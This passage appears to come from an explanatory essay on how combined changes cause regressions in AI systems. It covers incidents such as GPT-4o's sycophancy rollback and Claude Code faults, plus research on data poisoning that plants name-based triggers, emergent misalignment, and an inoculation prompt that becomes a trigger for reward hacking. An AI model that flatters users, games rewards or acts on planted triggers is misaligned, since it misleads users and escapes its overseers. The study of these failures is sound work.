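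Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If developers add one new signal with 30% of the weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. If they add both, the primary signal keeps only 40% of the weight, and the candid answer's lead becomes

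0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = −1.

With both changes in place, training favours flattery. Each change alone cuts the non-flattering answer's lead from 2 points to 0.5, and together they remove 3 points, which puts the flattering answer ahead. The two changes don't interact on this scale, because their effects add. A developer who checked only which answer wins would find each change harmless alone and see the harm only when they were combined. Developers can therefore catch some bad combinations early by measuring how close each change brings the model to bad behaviour.

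GPT-4o's changes are suspected of combining in this way, but it isn't clear that they did. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so a change could look beneficial alone and still make the model more sycophantic. The ratings reward might have caused the problem by itself. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, leaned towards that explanation, suggesting that this reward was too easy for the model to exploit. But Lambert relied on OpenAI's account, so this is an interpretation and not independent evidence. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train versions with each change alone and measure their sycophancy.

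### The testers who thought something was off

The update did well on most of OpenAI's evaluations, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

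A staged release is a good way to find crashes, because users recognize a crash as a fault. It can miss flattery, which can raise the ratings a company uses to judge the trial. A larger trial with the same measurements might only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

Testers' unease is weak evidence, but it can be worth acting on. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. If they report unease, the chance that the update is bad rises from 10% to about 36%. That would justify delaying the update to find out what is bothering them, even though it is probably fine.

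OpenAI watched the new version for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It can now block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and user trials look good. The company also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for some updates, and notes on each update's known limitations.

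### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. The faults were in the software that runs Claude, so Anthropic could fix them without retraining any models.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. If the second change would have misdirected no requests on its own, the interaction in that hour was 16 − 0.8 − 0 = 15.2 percentage points. This is better evidence of an interaction than OpenAI has published about GPT-4o, because Anthropic measured the effect before and after the second change. But what the second change would have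 done alone still has to be inferred.

The second fault was an ordinary regression. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious mistakes in code. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the most likely. At a setting called temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers found that at this setting the software occasionally dropped that token on Google's TPU chips, so they added a workaround.

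They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the *compiler*, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified version, one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, and the next rounds the same token's probability to 0.4004. If the second step keeps only tokens that reach the recorded maximum, it discards the most probable one.

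In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers released a rewrite that corrected the rounding, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the software also used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results. This happened only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together under certain model configurations. The workaround had been masking these errors, and removing it exposed users of Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models to them.

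As in the thermostat example, the changes exposed a hidden fault. The rewrite corrected the rounding. If Anthropic had released the rewrite first and removed the workaround a week later, the errors would probably have started with the removal, and engineers would have known which change to investigate.

Anthropic's engineers knew why they had added this workaround, and had even written a small program that reproduced the rounding problem, but they didn't know that the workaround also hid another fault. The usual advice is to record why a workaround exists, so that nobody removes it by accident. Engineers can use the record to see which test to repeat, but they should also treat the removal as a new change and try it on a few users first, because the workaround may hide faults they don't know about.

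A record would also have been useful for the approximate method, which engineers had chosen because the exact one was too slow. While investigating, they found that the exact method was no longer too slow and switched to it. If someone had regularly checked whether the original reason still applied, they might have removed the faulty code before it did any harm.

The overlap made the faults harder to diagnose. In an early notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic blamed a single software rollout for 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Claude Opus 4.1. Users of different models and platforms saw different symptoms, and the token fault could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could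 read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the routine change in how servers shared work.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, Anthropic had another set of overlapping problems, this time in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Problem |
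|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every turn |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output | Coding quality fell |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown that it made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster to respond, and the company misjudged whether users would prefer intelligence or speed. The second was an ordinary bug that made Claude gradually lose its record of why it had made earlier choices. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repeated itself. The two changes overlapped for 12 days, but Anthropic gave no evidence that either made the other worse. The third started six days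 after engineers had fixed the bug, so the episode was a series of partly overlapping regressions.

The third change may also have involved an interaction. Anthropic told Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It found no regression in several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

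Anthropic said the instruction had done harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the instruction from the new prompt can show that it does harm there, but to find out whether it would be harmless without the other changes, engineers would also have to add it to the old prompt. The earlier tests don't settle this, because they may have missed the drop by covering fewer kinds of task. A small drop is also easy to miss. If the share of tasks solved fell from 70% to 67%, engineers would need about 3,700 separate tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer by giving both versions the same tasks.

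An internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests without a pause that long would not trigger it. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

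The bug involved Claude Code, the model's reasoning feature, and the interface through which Claude Code calls the model. When Anthropic later asked Opus 4.7 to review the faulty change, with access to the code of the related systems, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Reviewers of the 737 MAX similarly needed to see the systems around a change.

Anthropic said it would have more staff use the exact public version, evaluate every change to the system prompt on each model, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said it would test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually.

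### Finding the change responsible

Removing ten changes one at a time takes ten tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Removal fails if two changes are each enough to cause the problem, because the problem remains whichever one engineers remove. They can find such changes by adding each one alone to the old version, which takes ten more tests. Even then, they could miss the cause if there are two separate pairs of changes and either pair is enough to cause the problem, but no single change is. These tests are easier to run on lines in a prompt than on training changes, because each test of a training change may require retraining the model.

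Investigators can also stop too soon after finding several small causes. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller problems rather than a single large fault. The problems included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team removed more than 60 software switches to reduce the number of possible causes, and moved all staff to the setup that customers used.

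The team's list of causes missed a regression. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced it to a security change that first reached users on 1 October 2025 and remained until January 2026. Because of the change, programs started by Codex could run with different settings from the user's own. Developers merged a fix the day after Fitch reported the cause. The first complaints began around mid-September, before the change reached users, so the team was probably right that there were several causes.

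A controlled comparison suggests that these problems are common in the software around a model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, while keeping the model the same. The share of programming tasks solved did not improve significantly, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every documented example of declining quality had passed the project's automated checks. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but a company could use the same method to separate the effects of its software from those of its model.

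Training changes can be harder to contain. OpenAI rewarded a playful style in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality and unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of all mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. Because a single change had spread beyond its intended setting, testing combinations of changes would not have been the obvious way to find the problem.

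Reversing a bad change can also expose a hidden fault. On 25 July 2026, a new configuration disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI products for about 50 minutes, until engineers restored the old one. They had tried to block the new configuration, but an undetected bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly, OpenAI (2026) explained. An automated process then reinstalled the configuration, causing a second disruption of about half an hour. The bug did no harm until engineers needed the block, so they could have found it earlier only by deliberately trying to install something they had blocked.

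## Where engineering lessons fail for trained neural networks

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic traced many faults in their systems to a setting, a server or a line of code. ChatGPT's habit of using goblin metaphors was harder to isolate because training had put it into the model's weights. Engineering methods usually assume that people can write down what each part must do, that parts affect one another through interfaces, that a change stays roughly where engineers put it, and that the rest of the machine doesn't alter itself in response. These assumptions all hold less well for a trained network, though none fails completely.

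### Requirements in the form of examples

Mars Polar Lander's programmers worked from a specification that was missing a sentence, and investigators could later identify the omission. A developer can also write down how a model should behave, but can't translate that document into weights. Instead, the developer supplies examples or a score, and training finds weights that fit them. Many kinds of behaviour may fit the same examples. If the examples contain only unsafe code, the model could learn to write unsafe code, or it could learn to harm whoever asks for help.

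A score only stands in for what the developer wants. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and argued that AI tests and training rewards share this weakness, since either can improve while the quality it represents remains uncertain. For example, if a company measures only the share of dangerous requests its model refuses, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, therefore count refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests separately when they test fine-tuned models for lost safety.

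Many researchers also compare scores without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used either.

Aircraft requirements can be incomplete too, but an engineer who finds a missing one can usually work out which part of the design has to change. The developer of a neural network has to add examples or adjust the score, train again, and then check what else has changed.

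### Combining changes without interfaces

The teams responsible for an aircraft's engines and ventilation work on separate systems and can read each other's specifications. Two changes to a neural network usually have no such separation, because both alter the same weights. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested 417 combinations of fact editing, knowledge removal (*unlearning*) and compression, up from 310 in the paper's first version (2024). The unlearning experiments targeted hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Most of the work used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights.

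The researchers applied each pair of changes in both orders. *Order-free error* measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and *order sensitivity* measures the gap between the two. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂,

order-free error = 1 − max(*s*₁, *s*₂)

order sensitivity = |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Suppose 60% of a model's edited facts are correct if developers edit first and compress afterwards, and 90% are correct if they compress first. The order-free error (the error under the better order) is 0.1, and the order sensitivity (the difference between the two orders) is 0.3, so compressing first avoids most of the errors. If another pair of methods gives 50% accuracy in both orders, its order sensitivity is 0 but its order-free error is 0.5, and changing the order will not help.

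The paper's text defines order-free error using the higher of the two orders' scores, but its first formula has "min" instead of "max". The published results match the text. For the editing method MEMIT and the compression method Wanda, edit success was 70.1% with editing first and 94.6% with compression first. The paper reports an order-free error of 0.05, which is 1 − 0.946 after rounding. The lower score would have given 0.30.

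Unlike the subtraction test, neither measure compares a combination with each change alone. Editing with MEMIT alone raised edit success from 2% to 89%, and compressing with Wanda alone left it at 2%. By that test, the interaction is harmful if editing comes first (68 − 87 − 0 = −19 points) and helpful if compression does (93 − 87 − 0 = +6 points).

The 70% figure may be a fluke, though. When Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of the 25% in that test, edit success was higher, at 85%. When the researchers added unlearning after editing and compression, edit success was 99.5%, and unlearning seems unlikely to have repaired edits that compression had destroyed. The order of the steps also made almost no difference to edit success with MEMIT and Wanda in two other models.

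Other order effects are larger and more consistent. With an unlearning method called gradient difference, the order of unlearning and editing changed edit success by 40 to 67 points across three ways of editing facts, but with a different unlearning method, RMU, it changed edit success by no more than 1 point.

No single order of interventions was best in every case. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* recommends compressing early and editing last, but edits made by fine-tuning did better before the compression method GPTQ than after it (79% against 43%). The unlearning method RMU also removed slightly more dangerous knowledge when applied before the compression method Wanda. A telephone company could manage many conflicts between its features by putting them in one fixed order, but a model developer has to find a suitable order for each set of methods.

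Most of these effects would not show up on a general exam. Reversing the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed edit success by 24 points but the score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by only 0.3 points.

Physical separation didn't explain which changes were compatible. A network calculates in successive stages called *layers*. The methods RMU and MEMIT worked well together when RMU changed layer 3 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, but they worked just as well when the researchers made them change the same layers. The researchers concluded that compatibility depended more on how precisely each method targeted particular knowledge than on which layers it changed.

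Some researchers want to build the missing separation into the network. As a network processes text, it computes numbers called *activations*, and certain directions in the space of these numbers correspond to concepts. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, strengthening one concept by 10 units also strengthens the other by 3, which wouldn't happen if the directions were at right angles. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, propose training networks so that these directions are almost at right angles. This would be closer to aircraft design, in which engineers create separation deliberately.

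### Clean data that strengthens bad data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where checking training data in parts would also fail. In this check, a reviewer would train a small model on each data set and approve the set if nothing bad happened.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these "poisoned" examples never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Clean examples alone produced no German in a similar test,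 so essentially all of the effect came from the interaction between the poisoned and clean examples.

Strangely, lists of numbers written by one model can pass on its habit of speaking German to another model trained on them. Earlier research found that this kind of transfer requires both models to start with the same weights.

Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra training that came with the extra data wasn't the cause. Removing the name eliminated the effect in all nine versions the researchers tried.

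Their explanation resembles ordinary reasoning about causes. Someone who feels ill after every dinner of oysters and wine can't tell which is to blame. If they then feel fine after many dinners with wine but no oysters, they will blame the oysters. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, and training mostly links German to the number task, which ordinary conversations don't contain. The clean examples include the task without German, so training links German to the name instead.

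Clarke and colleagues also expressed this as a simple statistical model. With *p* poisoned examples and *k* closely matching clean ones, the share of the habit that appears when a prompt contains the name is

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *k*)),

where *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones gives *L* ≈ 0.76. That is close to the observed 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

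The effect also occurred with the *inoculation prompt*, a safeguard in which developers openly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Clarke and colleagues attached such a prompt to examples of gaming a task's grading criteria. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same prompt. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one, so the clean data had helped make the prompt a trigger for misalignment.

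These experiments used small models and data that the researchers designed to cause trouble. General instructions did not work in place of clean number lists, and one model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. But a similar effect appeared in a small program that recognises handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models. Reviewers who approve data sets one at a time can miss their combined effect, as reviewers of the 737 MAX did when they approved its changes one at a time.

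### Narrow training with broad effects

Engineers expect a change to affect roughly the part they changed. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, the first reported case of emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly, and arguments for eradicating humanity.

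*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control that the original researchers ran. They trained on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to explain the change. Without the classroom setting, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions.

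Changing the pace of training may not avoid the problem. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misalignment usually grew as models fitted the narrow data better. In tests on one model and one data set, the paper compared several schedules for how quickly training changes the weights, and none kept the model clearly better aligned while fitting the data equally well. Training on highly rated human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, although low-rated answers caused more. This suggests that some of the damage comes from the model losing its earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains.

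Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful "persona", a way of speaking and behaving that the model had already learned from human writing. Other explanations emphasise the intent that the data implies, or features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation used different data, models and training, so their results can't show which one is right. The original control, the educational version of the code, also doesn't always have the same effect. When Nadaf trained a smaller model on it, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version.

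Measurement is also in dispute. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published results for eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 data sets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the training topic, and divided each increase by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 80% scores 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. In Qwen3.8-27B, the training method could alter attention in only 16 of 64 layers, so training may have affected this model less than the others.

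The usual short test, a set of eight questions, can also miss the damage. On average, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on these questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. After an edit, a programmer can use a map of function calls to choose which tests to rerun, but a developer cannot tell from a set of programming examples that the fine-tuned model should be tested for discrimination.

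### Training around a fix

Adding a safeguard may lead people to take more risks, but it leaves most mechanical parts unchanged. For example, fitting a new sensor beside a valve doesn't change the valve's shape. During fine-tuning, however, every weight that developers haven't frozen can change in response to whatever else they have altered.

In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether a harmful persona exists in a model before harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used the main differences to define a *subspace*, a small set of directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. Subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped 657 times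 as much as random subspaces would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice and tried to keep the persona from taking hold:

| Experiment | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | 27.5% |
| Block weight changes along the subspace | 26.6%, against 26.7% without the block |

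Adding the subspace to the original model without any fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the subspace can cause the behaviour in this model.

The block on weight changes acted on the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Unlike removing the subspace from the activations, it had almost no effect. Training apparently reached the same behaviour through other changes to the weights. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments also trained different parts of the network.

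Nadaf had required in advance that the model keep nearly all of its narrow trained behaviour, but the fix that worked reduced the score for that behaviour from 0.90 to 0. The behaviour was giving bad advice, so losing it was not a problem in itself. But the experiment doesn't show that developers can keep what a model learns from a data set and remove only the side effects.

Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning cut misalignment by only 36%, and three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights failed. In one, the component Nadaf removed made up 0.3% of the total weight change.

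A fix during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering. They ran each version only once, on a single model, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment.

A model's weights usually stop changing when training ends, so a released model doesn't rebuild itself around a safeguard in this way. Further fine-tuning can bring the problem back. Seth and colleagues cite research in which light fine-tuning restored dangerous behaviour that unlearning had seemed to remove.

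### Behaviour with a location

Some behavior in a network is partly localized. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a direction in the activations that influences whether a model refuses a request. Seth and colleagues report that when developers fine-tune a model on ordinary data, such as medical or legal text, the loss of safety tracks damage to this direction. Other researchers dispute how separate refusal is, because they found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from changes affecting ability.

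Even a behaviour with a clear location can be exposed to changes made for other reasons, as the 737 MAX's stabiliser was.

Knowing where a fault is can help with repairing it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They looked for the *attention heads* (units that move information between words) that contributed most to misalignment. Out of 368 candidates, they chose five in each model, three of which were the same in every model. They then replaced the outputs of those five with those of the same heads in the original model.

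| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. This is a much more selective repair than most of Nadaf's, and it worked after training. But it left substantial misalignment, and the researchers tested it on only nine prompts, with 144 answers per condition. It also requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one to supply the replacement outputs.

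Other targeted changes can reduce a model's general performance only modestly. In experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, MEMIT alone achieved 89% edit success and lowered the general exam score from 62% to 61%. RMU alone reduced the score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 58% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the exam score to 57%. When the researchers used both methods, edit success was above 95% and the dangerous-knowledge score stayed near 30%, whichever method was applied first. A developer can therefore sometimes combine separate fixes without knowing exactly where in the model each behaviour is, but has to test whether a particular pair is compatible.

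### Advantages over aircraft

Because developers can copy a model, they can isolate the cause of a change in its behaviour. For example, Clarke and colleagues showed that the name Michael mattered by training copies with and without it.

Developers can also search for side effects they haven't thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this search. The program gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change. A language model reads a sample of the paired answers and proposes a difference, such as the changed model giving more warnings. Another language model then scores new answers against that description without being told which version wrote them. The program keeps the difference only if the scores separate the two versions more reliably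 than chance would, after allowing for the number of differences tested.

To test the program, the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personalities. In every run, the program identified the right one from prompts about other personalities. When applied to a model with edited facts, it confirmed differences in about 37 of 50 groups of prompts from one collection and 41 of 135 from another. Edits meant for particular facts can therefore have wide effects, though a detectable difference may be harmless. The program also won't find a dangerous behaviour if none of its prompts brings it out.

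A developer may get some warning before making a change. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer each question afterwards. Such predictions could help developers choose tests, but they explained only 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

If a change goes wrong, a company that has kept the old weights can restore them exactly, as OpenAI did after an update made ChatGPT flatter users. Restoring them doesn't undo harm already done, and a company that has published a model's weights can't recall everyone's copies.

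Developers can also train for several aims at once, so that they don't have to add one fix after another. Unlearning shows the benefit. A simple method, gradient ascent, just makes the model worse at predicting text about a dangerous subject. Gradient difference also rewards it for predicting ordinary text:

total error = *α* × (error on ordinary text) − (error on dangerous text),

where *α* sets how much the ordinary text matters. In the experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, gradient ascent left the model scoring 46% on dangerous knowledge and 50% on the general exam, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. Gradient difference achieved 26% and 52%, and the model could still predict ordinary text well.

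Joint training protects only what developers include in it. Gradient difference was also the method for which changing the order of application changed edit success by up to 67 points, probably because the ordinary text used in training did not contain the edited facts. Developers would have to add those facts to the training objective, along with every other behaviour they want to keep and can measure.

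### Which lessons transfer

Engineering advice that depends on knowing which part does what generally transfers less well to trained neural networks than advice about the whole system's behaviour, which developers can test without understanding the weights.

| Engineering lesson | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what each part must do | Partly | Developers can specify behaviour, but training works from examples and scores that only stand in for it |
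| Compare specifications at each interface | Mostly outside the model | The surrounding software has interfaces, but changes to the weights rarely do |
| Test changes alone and together | Yes, often more easily | Developers can copy a model and repeat the experiment, although retraining a large one is expensive |
| Put changes in a fixed order | Partly | Order can matter a great deal, but the best order depends on the methods and the goal |
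| Trace what a change affects and rerun those tests | Weakly | Narrow training can alter unrelated behaviour, and predictions of where are still rough |
| Find the faulty part and replace it | Sometimes | Replacing a few attention heads reduced misalignment, but several edits to the weights failed |
| Check whether a safeguard creates a new hazard | Yes | An inoculation prompt can become a trigger, and steering during training can backfire |
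| Count on safeguards failing independently | Only after measuring it | Techniques that rely on similar training may fail under the same conditions |
| Start from the losses and control the whole system | Yes | Limits on a model's access and actions don't require an explanation of its weights, though a capable model may try to get around them |
| Release gradually and keep the old version | Yes | Restoring old weights is exact, but a trial finds only the problems that someone measures or reports |
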